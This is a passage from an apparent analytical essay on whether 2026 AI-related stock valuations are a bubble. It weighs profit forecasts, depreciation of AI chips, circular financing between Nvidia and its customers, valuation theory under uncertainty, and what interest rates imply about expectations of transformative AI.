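Most of the people who make this case earn more when markets rise. Banks such as Goldman Sachs collect fees for arranging share and bond sales, and wealth managers such as Truist Wealth and Carlson's employer, Ritholtz Wealth Management, have more money to manage. After the fall in early November, Morgan Stanley and UBS called the selling overdone, and Morgan Stanley advised clients to buy (樊, 2026, *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？*).

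Not all banks gave the answer that suited them, though. Citi downgraded technology shares that same week. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs said in June, in the bank's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), that the economics of AI were more questionable than two years earlier. A bank that only wanted to sell shares would also have had little reason to publish the $9 trillion estimate. Self-interest is more likely to affect which ratio a bank puts first. The arithmetic behind both ratios is sound, but shares look cheap on the forward ratio and expensive on the cyclically adjusted one.

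### Whether the profit forecasts can be trusted

Critics object that the forward ratio relies on profit forecasts that are themselves in dispute. The ratio fell by 20% between January and November 5, but profits 20% below forecast would erase that decline. By July analysts expected S&P 500 profits to grow 25% over the coming year, and some worried that the forecasts themselves were the bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of ‘earnings bubble’* (2026). MarketWatch notes that analysts' forecasts for the year ahead have tended to be too high. The growth also depends on few companies. Carlson reports that ten produced about two-thirds of the increase in S&P 500 profits in 2026, and that Nvidia and the memory chip maker Micron alone produced a third.

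The defenders reply that profit forecasts for the next 12 months are usually fairly accurate. Yardeni (2026), in *Are Analysts Irrationally Exuberant About Both Tech and Non-Tech Earnings?*, says that the forecasts track actual profits closely, except that analysts don't see recessions coming. In 2026 the forecasts were far too low. People who bought the index in January paid about 22 times the profit that analysts then expected for the year. By October, analysts had raised their forecasts enough that the January price was only about 18.5 times the year's expected profit.

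Profit forecasts for 2027 also held steady during the early November fall, according to Citi. The S&P 500 closed on December 4 at about 17 times the 2027 forecast. Goldman Sachs is more cautious and expects US profit growth to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Applying 11% growth to the $370 estimate for 2026 raises the ratio only to about 18.

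This is a good answer about 2027, unless there is a recession. It is much less useful for judging whether the shares are worth their price, since most of a share's value comes from later profits. Another Goldman Sachs note, which teiss quotes, found that distant profits made up a larger part of US share values than usual, as they had in the dot-com boom. A share price can therefore depend on very hopeful assumptions about the 2030s even when its forward ratio is ordinary.

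The better evidence for this view is that buyers did not expect all of the new profits to last. Chip companies' profits rose 200%. If investors had expected the companies to keep all of that increase, and had gone on paying the same multiple of profits, the shares would have tripled. The shares rose 40%, as if buyers expected a little less than half of current profits to last. Those buyers were cautious, but they will still have overpaid if only a quarter lasts.

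## The view that the profits themselves are temporarily inflated

In March 2026 John Higgins of Capital Economics argued that one AI bubble, in price-earnings ratios, had already burst while another was still growing. Higgins found that technology valuations had fallen since about October 2025 and were at their lowest since the pandemic (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?* (Tatananni) describes the measure as the premium that buyers pay for technology shares. That premium peaked at nearly 75% in late 2024, compared with more than 150% in the dot-com bubble.

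Higgins thought the second bubble, which he called rare, might be "in the earnings themselves". He saw a weak economy as a greater danger than disappointing demand for AI, since it could reduce AI companies' profits even if that demand held up. The war in Iran had already stopped helium production in Qatar, which supplies about a third of the helium that chipmakers and other users need.

He did not conclude that shares were cheap. In June he warned that the S&P 500's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio had risen by more than 12 points since the start of 2023, according to Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026). Either an earnings bubble or lasting profit growth would explain why that ratio was high while the forward ratio was low.

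Others made similar arguments that summer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*, cites Peter Berezin of BCA Research, the economist Steve Hanke and, in August, Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs, who had written in 2023 that AI was not a bubble. By late September O'Mahony was reporting the view that an earnings bubble might be a bigger risk than a valuation bubble.

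Share prices have collapsed before even when price-earnings ratios were low. Montgomery Investment Management notes that US bank shares cost 11 to 13 times profits just before the 2008 financial crisis, and that shipping shares cost only 4 times profits before they plunged in 2022. Chip sales also rise and fall with the business cycle. They grew by about 7% a year from 1990 to 2025 and then roughly doubled in one year.

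Berezin adds that earnings bubbles are hard to spot because analysts "typically only cut profit estimates after stocks have already fallen". If he is right, the steady profit forecasts of early November 2026 were weak evidence that profits would last.

It is harder to say how far profits are above normal. Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis of the broker Panmure Liberum calculated that the cyclically adjusted ratio would be 67.6 instead of about 41 if profit growth had been normal, according to 金融界's *AI狂潮掩盖危险信号* (2026). Their adjustment looks too harsh, because the ratio already averages ten years of profits and they in effect cut that whole average by almost 40%.

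FT Alphaville's *This is nuts. When's the crash?* summarizes the view of Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, that profits are temporarily inflated by the immediate booking of sales, unrealized gains on investments and depreciation charges that he considers too low.

### How rising spending increases combined profits

When a cloud company buys chips, the supplier counts the sale as revenue immediately, but the buyer records the chips as property and deducts their cost from its profit over several years. Axios' *The AI-driven boom in profits comes with some caveats* (2026) explains that this timing difference can temporarily make companies as a group look more profitable than they are.

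Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips from a supplier with a 60% profit margin and depreciates their cost evenly over five years. In the first year, the supplier earns $60 billion and the buyer records $20 billion of depreciation. Their combined reported profit rises by $40 billion before anyone has paid for an AI service.

If the cloud company then stops buying, the supplier earns nothing more from it, and the two report a combined loss of $20 billion in each of the next four years. Over all five years they lose $40 billion, which correctly matches what the chips cost to make, but they report a gain in the first year and losses only after that.

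For any pattern of spending, let S be the amount spent in a given year, m the supplier's margin and L the number of years over which the buyer writes off the chips. Before any AI sales, combined profit in year t is

mSₜ − (Sₜ + Sₜ₋₁ + … + Sₜ₋ₗ₊₁)/L, where the subscript l stands for L

The table applies this to four spending paths, with a 60% margin and a five-year life.

| Chip purchases | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
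|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, then none | +$40bn | −$20bn | −$20bn | −$20bn | −$20bn |
| $100 billion every year | +$40bn | +$20bn | $0 | −$20bn | −$40bn |
| Growing 50% a year | +$40bn | +$40bn | +$40bn | +$40bn | +$40bn |
| Growing 50% a year until year 4, then level | +$40bn | +$40bn | +$40bn | +$40bn | −$27.5bn |

With level spending, depreciation reaches $100 billion in year five while the supplier still earns only $60 billion. As the last row shows, combined profit drops even if spending only stops growing. With these inputs and no AI sales, purchases would have to grow by about 35% a year indefinitely to keep combined profit above zero.

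AI sales can fill the gap. With level spending, the two companies together break even in year five if the cloud company earns $40 billion from AI after running costs. The cloud company needs $100 billion to break even by itself.

The effect can reach other companies too. In an economy without a government or foreign trade, all spending on consumption and investment ends up as either wages or profits. Rearranging that equality gives a simple form of the profits equation associated with the economist Michał Kalecki:

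profits = investment + owners' consumption − workers' saving

In the example, suppose the $40 billion cost of making the chips goes to workers, who spend all of it at other companies. If those companies' costs don't rise, total first-year profits rise by $80 billion, the $100 billion investment less $20 billion of depreciation. The actual effect on US profits is smaller, partly because much of the hardware is imported. In Bedingfield's *Investment perspectives*, which applies the equation to US shares, the investor James Chanos calls the effect "the profits magic of capital spending booms".

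Government deficits also add to profits in the full version of the equation. Lichtenberg reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said $10 trillion to $12 trillion of deficit spending had inflated corporate profits. Some of the unusual profits may therefore have little to do with AI. The equation is also true by definition, so it cannot by itself show that investment caused the profits.

### The gap between spending and depreciation

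The cloud companies' accounts show the same pattern on a large scale. Fidelity calculates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta bought $434 billion of property and equipment in the year to March 2026 but charged only $149 billion of depreciation. If they kept buying at that rate, their yearly depreciation would eventually almost triple. Depreciation on the servers would catch up with spending in five or six years, but depreciation on the buildings would take much longer because companies write them off over as many as 40 years.

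Analysts expected the five companies, including Oracle, to have capital expenditure of about $760 billion in 2026 and depreciation and amortization of about $211 billion, according to 卜淑情 (2026), in *AI狂潮推高美股盈利，但华尔街警告*. They expected the companies' free cash flow to fall by 91%, to about $16 billion, while net profit rose by 25%, to $506 billion. Todd Castagno, an accounting analyst at Morgan Stanley, calls this a golden window in which everyone looks good. Depreciation can start even later if the data center for the chips is unfinished.

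Companies have already recorded some of the costs. Quarterly depreciation at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose from about $10 billion at the end of 2023 to nearly $22 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025, according to The Wealth Advisor. Investors know that more depreciation will follow, but not how much. The standard deviation of analysts' 2028 forecasts for Meta is 4% of the average forecast for revenue but 24% for depreciation and amortization, 卜淑情 reports. David Zion of Zion Research Group thinks the average depreciation forecast may be too low.

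### Gains on stakes in other companies

Investment gains, rather than depreciation, explain the most extreme profit figures of 2026. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in other technology companies and count increases in the value of those shares as profit, even if they have not sold any. In the second quarter, Alphabet recorded a net gain of $98 billion, which Axios traces mainly to its stake in SpaceX. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from its investment in Anthropic, according to FactSet.

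FactSet also found that Alphabet earned $9.11 per share that quarter, or $2.85 without the gain, so more than two-thirds of its profit came from a change in the value of assets it already owned. The effect was large enough to distort profit growth for the whole S&P 500, which was 47.4% from a year earlier but 28.8% without Alphabet and Amazon. The lower figure also excludes growth in the two companies' ordinary businesses, so it does not isolate the effect of the gains.

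Such gains can reverse quickly. In the third quarter Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30%, but its net profit fell by 24%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Net profit fell mainly because Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on shareholdings, after gaining $10.73 billion on them a year earlier. Investors can easily exclude these gains and losses, and growth is still strong without them. It is harder to judge whether the operating profits are reliable.

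### How long AI chips stay useful

Operating profit depends on how long companies assume their chips will last. Spreading the cost of $100 billion of chips over three years lowers profit by about $33 billion a year, while spreading it over six lowers profit by less than $17 billion a year. The total is the same, so a longer assumed life raises profits now and lowers them later. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, a company using the six-year schedule has to write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

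In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused large technology companies of overestimating how long their chips will last. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, while its customers assume that the old ones will last about twice as long. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, Fortune (2025) reported.

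The newsletter essay *The Useful Life Question* notes that Burry's estimate covers five companies. Spread evenly, it comes to about $59 billion a year before tax. If these are the same five cloud companies that analysts expected to earn $506 billion in 2026, the error would be serious, at roughly a tenth of their combined profit. Burry made his estimate before the companies raised their spending plans for 2026, so the same assumptions would now give a larger figure.

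Oracle declined to comment to Fortune, and Meta did not respond. Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* quotes Nvidia's reply that its customers write off chips over four to six years "based on real-world longevity and utilization patterns". Nvidia is right that a new model does not make an older chip useless, because the old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. But Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its products last.

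Every change that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made to the assumed lives of their equipment between 2020 and 2024 was an increase, according to Fidelity. Meta's annual report for 2024 shows that it lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers again in January 2025, to five and a half years. At about the same time, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. Both companies are well-informed buyers, yet they reached opposite conclusions, and outsiders cannot easily tell which was right.

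Rental prices offer a better test, because they show what an older chip can still earn. If rents fell by 30% a year, a chip would earn about 74% of its six-year rental income in its first three years. A company that spreads the chip's cost evenly over six years would have charged only half of it by then, so its early profits would be too high. If rents barely fell, spreading the cost evenly would be reasonable.

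The evidence from chip rental prices is mixed. In October 2024 the AI entrepreneur Eugene Cheah wrote that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, had fallen from about $8 an hour to about $2. But in November 2025 Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, told CNBC that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, another customer immediately rented them at 95% of the original price. He also said that CoreWeave's A100s, a model from 2020, were fully booked.

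The two accounts are compatible if the $8 rate was a brief price during a shortage and the long contract started at a much lower rate. Intrator's evidence counts against the claim that chips become worthless in two or three years, but it comes from a company that needs its old chips to keep their value, and from a time when computing power was scarce. If the building boom ended in a glut, rents for older chips would probably fall at the same time as sales of new ones.

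Even a five- or six-year life for chips is short for an investment of this size. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) points out that steel mills and railroad tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years. Much of cloud companies' future capital expenditure will have to go to replacing chips rather than adding capacity. That spending would support Nvidia's sales after the boom but leave less cash for the cloud companies' shareholders.

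### Circular financing

Depreciation affects when costs appear, while circular financing raises doubt about whether a supplier's sales reflect independent demand. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it. Kiplinger gives the example of Nvidia, which invested billions of dollars in Nebius, a company that rents out computing power and spends billions on Nvidia's chips.

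An illustrative investment of $2 billion, with the 60% margin used above, shows what each payment does:

1. Nvidia pays Nebius $2 billion and receives Nebius shares. It has exchanged one asset for another, so it reports no profit.
2. Nebius pays the $2 billion back to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia reports $2 billion of revenue and, after $0.8 billion of production costs, $1.2 billion of profit.
3. Nebius rents out the chips. Over five years it charges their cost against its own profit, at $0.4 billion a year.
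4. If Nebius' share price rises, Nvidia's stake becomes more valuable too.

After the second payment, Nvidia has its $2 billion back and has in effect swapped chips that cost $0.8 billion to make for shares priced at $2 billion. Its $1.2 billion profit is sound if the shares are worth what it paid, but a 60% fall in their value would cancel that profit.

Supplier finance is often harmless. A truck maker that lets a haulage company pay over five years still has a real customer, because the haulage company repays the loan with money from its own clients. Similarly, Nvidia's investment may help Nebius serve existing demand sooner, since Nebius has outside customers, including Microsoft. Supplier finance overstates demand if the customer would not have bought the equipment with funding from another source, or can pay for it only as long as the supplier keeps investing.

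Around 2000, telecom equipment makers inflated their sales by lending to their customers. In 1998 Lucent, then one of the largest, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that was building a network with Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. In 2009 a US appeals court upheld findings that Lucent had made Winstar buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, to increase Lucent's revenue. Those sales were real transactions, but they were a poor measure of how much equipment Winstar could use.

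Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer financing by 2000, or roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. Nvidia's investments look smaller beside its revenue. The $30 billion it agreed in February 2026 to invest in OpenAI equals about 8% of a year's data center sales at the pace of the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia has also funded other customers, so the total is higher. Nvidia mostly buys shares, whereas Lucent made loans. A customer doesn't have to repay money raised from selling shares, which makes bankruptcy less likely, but the supplier has no claim to repayment if the customer fails.

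Companies in the middle of the chain now bear much of the risk. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI has promised to buy computing power from Oracle, and Oracle needs chips to supply it. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle had nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that had not yet begun, while its contract with OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The technology critic Ed Zitron argues that Oracle's survival depends on OpenAI keeping its promise. The arrangement is an ordinary supply chain with one very large customer if OpenAI can pay Oracle with money from its users, but if it needs money from new investors, Oracle's sales to OpenAI will last only as long as investors keep funding it.

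### What would bring profits down

Fidelity expects the pressure to increase in 2027, when depreciation could grow by as much as 40%. Companies with shrinking margins tend to cut investment, as Amazon did three years earlier. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), cloud companies may start to report losses if they keep spending, but cutting back will reduce chipmakers' revenue and profits. The strategist Dhaval Joshi, who calls current profit margins "stratospheric and unsustainable", told Fortune that spending would most likely peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027.

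Most analysts expected a gentler outcome. 卜淑情 reports forecasts that growth in capital expenditure will slow after 2027, while the five cloud companies' net profit will keep growing by about 20% a year until 2029 and their free cash flow will recover to $387 billion. In the worked example, slower spending growth reduces combined profit. The forecasts can therefore come true only if income from AI grows fast enough to replace the building boom as the source of profit growth.

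Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Xinhua reports, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion even after depreciation. This is the best evidence against the idea that the profits are only a product of accounting, because the buyer of the equipment was earning more, not just the seller. It is weaker evidence of lasting demand, because some large cloud customers are AI developers that pay with investors' money.

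The damage from an earnings bubble would also be uneven. S&P 500 profits were on track to rise by more than 30% in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *This is the biggest threat to the AI-powered bull market* (2026), and ten companies accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. If those ten lost that year's profit gains, the index's profits would fall by about 15%, and a price-earnings ratio of 17 would rise to 20. Chip companies' profits would fall by two-thirds if they returned to their previous level, and the companies' share prices reflected only part of that fall.

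## The view that a small chance of very large gains justifies high prices

One year's inflated profits matter little to an investor who is paying mainly for a small chance of enormous profits much later. In 1999 the fund manager Bill Miller defended Amazon's share price on these grounds, saying that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff".

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi turned this intuition into a theory. In *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* (2006), they argued that technology shares were "not necessarily" overpriced in 2000.

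### Why uncertainty about growth raises a share's value

The theory starts from the formula P = D/(r − g), where P is the share price, D is next year's dividend, r is the discount rate and g is the dividend's annual growth rate. If r is 8% and investors are certain that g will be 4%, a share that pays $1 next year is worth $25. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth about $17 in the bad case and $50 in the good case, or about $33 on average. Expected growth is still 4%, but the value is a third higher because the good outcome adds $25 and the bad one subtracts only about $8.

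The working-paper version of Pastor and Veronesi (2004) gives a more extreme example. With a discount rate of 20%, a price of 50 times next year's dividend requires growth of 18% a year if investors know the growth rate. If growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 points, an average of 13.06% is enough to justify the same price. But the top of that range is 19.99%, almost equal to the discount rate, where the formula gives enormous values. Growth rates above 19% have a probability of only about 7% but account for more than 60% of the share's value.

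Their full model is less extreme because it assumes a roughly 1 in 20 chance each year that new competition wipes out the excess profits of Nasdaq companies. After that, their shares are worth only book value, the accounting value of their net assets. On March 10, 2000, when the Nasdaq index peaked, these companies traded at 8.55 times book value. Pástor and Veronesi asked how uncertain investors would have had to be to pay that much.

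In one version of the model, investors require shares in general to return 3 percentage points a year more than safe assets, and they expect Nasdaq companies' yearly return on book value to be 3 points higher than other companies'. If they are certain of that advantage, the model gives a price of 4.87 times book value. If their estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points, the price rises to 7.41 times book value, and at 3.38 points it matches the actual price.

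The economists then checked whether that much uncertainty was believable. With it, their model gives Nasdaq's returns a yearly standard deviation of about 47%, and the actual figure in 2000 was between 41% and 47%. Without uncertainty, the model gives only about 25%. Some prices failed this check. On assumptions that worked for Cisco and Yahoo, matching Amazon's price would have required returns with a standard deviation of 147%, far more than the economists considered plausible.

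This is a better defense than pointing out that the future is uncertain. It is still weak evidence that the prices were right, because shares that speculators had bid up too far would also have swung wildly. Pástor and Veronesi claimed only that the prices could be explained without irrational buyers.

### How prices can boom and fall without irrational buyers

The price of the $33 share can fall even without bad news about growth. If investors learn that growth will be exactly 4%, the average they already expected, the price drops to $25 because growth can no longer turn out higher. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied this reasoning to AI and predicted that price-earnings ratios would fall as AI's economic importance became clearer. Forward ratios did fall in 2026, although doubts about whether profits would last could also explain that.

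Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, added an explanation based on risk:

1. At first only a few companies use the new technology. Its failure would hurt few people, and investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they don't require much extra return.
2. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, and prices climb.
3. More good news makes it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt almost everyone, and owning other shares would no longer offer much protection. Investors require a higher return.
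4. Shortly before adoption, the higher required return outweighs the good news about profits, and prices fall.

Investors in the model do not expect the fall. The pattern looks predictable only in hindsight, because historians study the technologies that succeeded. As evidence, the economists found that the sensitivity of Nasdaq shares to the whole market doubled between 1997 and 2002, and that railroad shares became much more sensitive in the 1850s.

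Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using the original code and found a serious problem. Prices boom and fall only if the economy must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. If it can adopt at any time, risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising. This held for all 16 combinations of settings they show.

In the model, share prices must also fall while profits are still improving, but dot-com companies' profits collapsed along with their share prices. In Gutierrez and Ready's data, which run to the end of 2025, AI companies' share prices and profits rose together. The fall in share prices in early November 2026 seems to fit the model better, since profit forecasts held steady. But it is only weak support for the model, because analysts often cut their forecasts late and interest rates were rising for reasons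 outside the model.

The objection does not affect the 2006 argument, which needs only uncertainty about growth.

### The claim that markets still underprice AI

Some people think the possible gains from AI are so large that even record share prices do not reflect them. If AI could do most human work, growth would no longer depend on the number of workers. An economy that grows by 11% a year reaches about eight times its original size after 20 years, compared with about one and a half times at 2%.

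*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) presents underpricing as one of two possibilities. Because long-term interest rates were low, it argues, either AI that could transform the economy was decades away or markets were "radically underestimating" how soon it would arrive. Forecasts on the website Metaculus offer some support for the second possibility, since its users have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since the fall of 2023. Expectations of very fast growth are also common in Silicon Valley. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why these expectations were not yet visible in interest rates.

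People who fear that AI will take their jobs also have a reason to pay more for AI shares than the average payoff would justify. They may buy the shares as insurance, since the shares would pay off just when wages fell. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) explores this motive.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates offer a test because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. They would rather borrow and spend some of the money now, which pushes up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore predict a large rise in real rates in both cases. A simple version of the standard formula is

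i = ρ + p + γc

Here i is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event that makes money worthless, c is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, a rise in expected consumption growth from 2% to 11% adds 18 percentage points to the real rate. Uncertainty about consumption makes people save more, which lowers the rate somewhat.

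Actual rates are far from that level. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yield 2.95% above inflation, according to Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. If γ is 2 and there is no impatience or risk of catastrophe, that real rate corresponds to consumption growth of about 1.5% a year, which is ordinary.

Real rates did rise in 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that real rates accounted for most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and late September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports another jump, from 2.63% to 2.92%, between November 6 and 16. But expectations of AI-driven wealth are only one possible cause. In Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts blamed inflation fears, central bank policy and heavy borrowing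 by technology companies for that spring's rise in yields. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI companies' bonds could add long-term debt to the market equal to as much as an eighth of the US Treasury's own long-term debt sales that year.

Low rates are strong evidence against a high probability of explosive growth soon, but weak evidence for or against a small one. Under the same formula, with bond prices averaged over the possible outcomes, a 10% chance of 11% growth over the next decade adds about 0.9 percentage points to the ten-year real yield. A 1% chance adds less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the other influences on bonds.

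Some economists doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings valuable new products, for instance, people may want to save to buy them later. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth accelerates from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero, because the people who benefit from AI do not set the price of safe bonds.

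### How bond yields moved when new AI models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested the link between AI news and interest rates. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured changes in US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. They also tried a window of 15 days on each side.

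Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result at least this extreme was 3.9% in the shorter window and 13.2% in the longer one. A stricter test gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is fairly good for the weeks closest to a release and weak for the longer period.

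The economists then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved closer or further away around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer and showed no significant change around the other 13. That pattern makes it less likely that the falls were a coincidence, but Chow and his colleagues' theory predicts that yields rise on news that brings fast growth closer.

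In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these effects seem surprisingly large, and they discuss three other explanations:

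- AI may enrich people who own shares while other households expect lower incomes and buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's model.
- AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain. Ricardo Caballero argues that these savings push interest rates down and help to sustain high share prices.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 points.

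The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the model releases, which is some evidence that safer public finances do not explain the fall in yields. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. One possible reason is that bond buyers care about who receives the gains from AI as well as their size.

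The bond results can therefore support opposite conclusions. When the first version of the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The paper's 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously, because news about AI moves bonds that have no direct connection to it.

The results for shares give less support to the case for high prices. If a small chance of enormous gains made up much of Nvidia's value, releases that brought advanced AI closer should have lifted its share price. Neither Nvidia nor the S&P 500 moved clearly around the releases. Share prices are so volatile that a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 30 releases, but a large one should have been visible.

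### Why shareholders may miss the gains

Even if growth accelerates, today's shareholders may not get richer. The first reason is the discount rate. The $25 share in the earlier example has payments growing by 4% and a discount rate of 8%. The table shows what the share would be worth today at different discount rates during the boom if AI raised growth to 11% for 20 years before both rates returned to normal.

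| Discount rate during the 20-year boom | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| 8%, unchanged | $65 |
| 15%, up by as much as growth | $24 |
| 20%, roughly as in Maresca's model | $14 |
| 22%, up by twice as much as growth | $11 |

If the discount rate, the return that investors require, rises by as much as growth, shareholders gain nothing from the faster growth. This can happen whether safe interest rates rise or fall. Chow and his colleagues expect safe rates to rise. In Maresca's model they fall, but the extra return that investors require from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Either change would make future profits worth less today. Shareholders do well if growth speeds up and the return they require stays about the same.

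New competitors could also take the profits. When Pástor and Veronesi reduced the expected time until competition arrives from 20 years to 15, the profitability advantage needed to explain Nasdaq's price rose from 3 percentage points a year to about 5. The most valuable AI company of 2040 may not exist yet, in which case shareholders in today's leaders would have no claim on it.

A company can also grow quickly while its payments per share grow slowly. If total payments rise by 6% a year but the company issues 2% more shares each year, payments per share grow by only about 4%. At a discount rate of 8%, the share is then worth $25 instead of $50. This dilution does not hurt shareholders if the company sells the new shares at a fair price and earns a good return on the money, but it does if the company needs constant new funding just to keep up with its rivals.

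Governments will also take part of the gains. Kung and his colleagues estimate that US federal revenue rises by about 1.07% for every 1% of extra GDP, so the government's share of GDP would grow slightly in a boom under existing law. Congress might tax AI profits more heavily if many people lost their jobs. It could also cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003, using up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

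### What probability a price implies

The weakness of this view is that a small chance of a huge gain can excuse almost any price. To test it, someone has to say how likely the gain is and how large it would be. Suppose a share is worth L in an ordinary future and H in an exceptional one. If q is the probability of the exceptional future, the share's value is qH + (1 − q)L. Setting this equal to the price P gives

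q = (P − L)/(H − L)

The share worth $25 in an ordinary future would be worth $65 (H) in the 20-year boom with an unchanged discount rate. A price of $50 would then require a 62.5% chance of the boom (q), which is not small. If a company's profits only kept pace with the boom, a small chance of even two decades of 11% growth would not justify paying double the ordinary price. The argument works only for companies that would capture far more than their present share of profits.

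The table shows the probability needed for other prices and payoffs, both as multiples of the share's ordinary value.

| Price today | Payoff of 5 times | Payoff of 10 times | Payoff of 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 times | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 times | 25% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 times | 50% | 22% | 4% |

The same calculation works for the whole AI sector, using Goldman Sachs' estimates of $9 trillion for AI's extra profits at all US companies and $14 trillion to $27 trillion for AI-related companies' gains in market value. Suppose an exceptional future would make those extra profits worth ten times as much, or $90 trillion, more than the whole US stock market was worth in November 2026. If AI-related companies received all of the profits, a $14 trillion gain would imply a 6% chance of that future, and a $27 trillion gain would imply a 22% chance. If they received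 only half, the chances would be 23% and 56%.

A 6% chance is compatible with the bond market, but a 56% chance is very hard to reconcile with it unless Maresca or Caballero is right about interest rates. Both figures are calculated as if a dollar were equally valuable in every future. The true probability needed to justify the share prices would be higher if AI made everyone rich, because an extra dollar would then matter less, and lower if the shares paid off while most people were losing their incomes.

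Small changes in the probability of an exceptional future can also explain large falls in price. If Nvidia would be worth $3 trillion in an ordinary future and $30 trillion in an exceptional one, its market value of nearly $6 trillion on October 6 implied that the exceptional future had a probability of about 11%. Its value of $3.6 trillion on November 19 implied about 2%. An investor could call both prices fair unless they had stated those numbers in advance, in which case they would have to explain what made the exceptional future five times less likely in six weeks.

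## What statistical tests and the price falls of autumn 2026 show

Some economists look for signs of a bubble without estimating such probabilities or forecasting profits. They test whether share prices are accelerating as they would in a bubble, or they tally the outcomes of similar booms in the past. The price falls of autumn 2026 provide further evidence, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

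### Why a bubble should make prices accelerate

The share from earlier examples has future payments worth $33 at a discount rate of 8%. If it trades at $50, the extra $17 depends entirely on resale. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that this bubble component has to grow at the return investors require for as long as it lasts.

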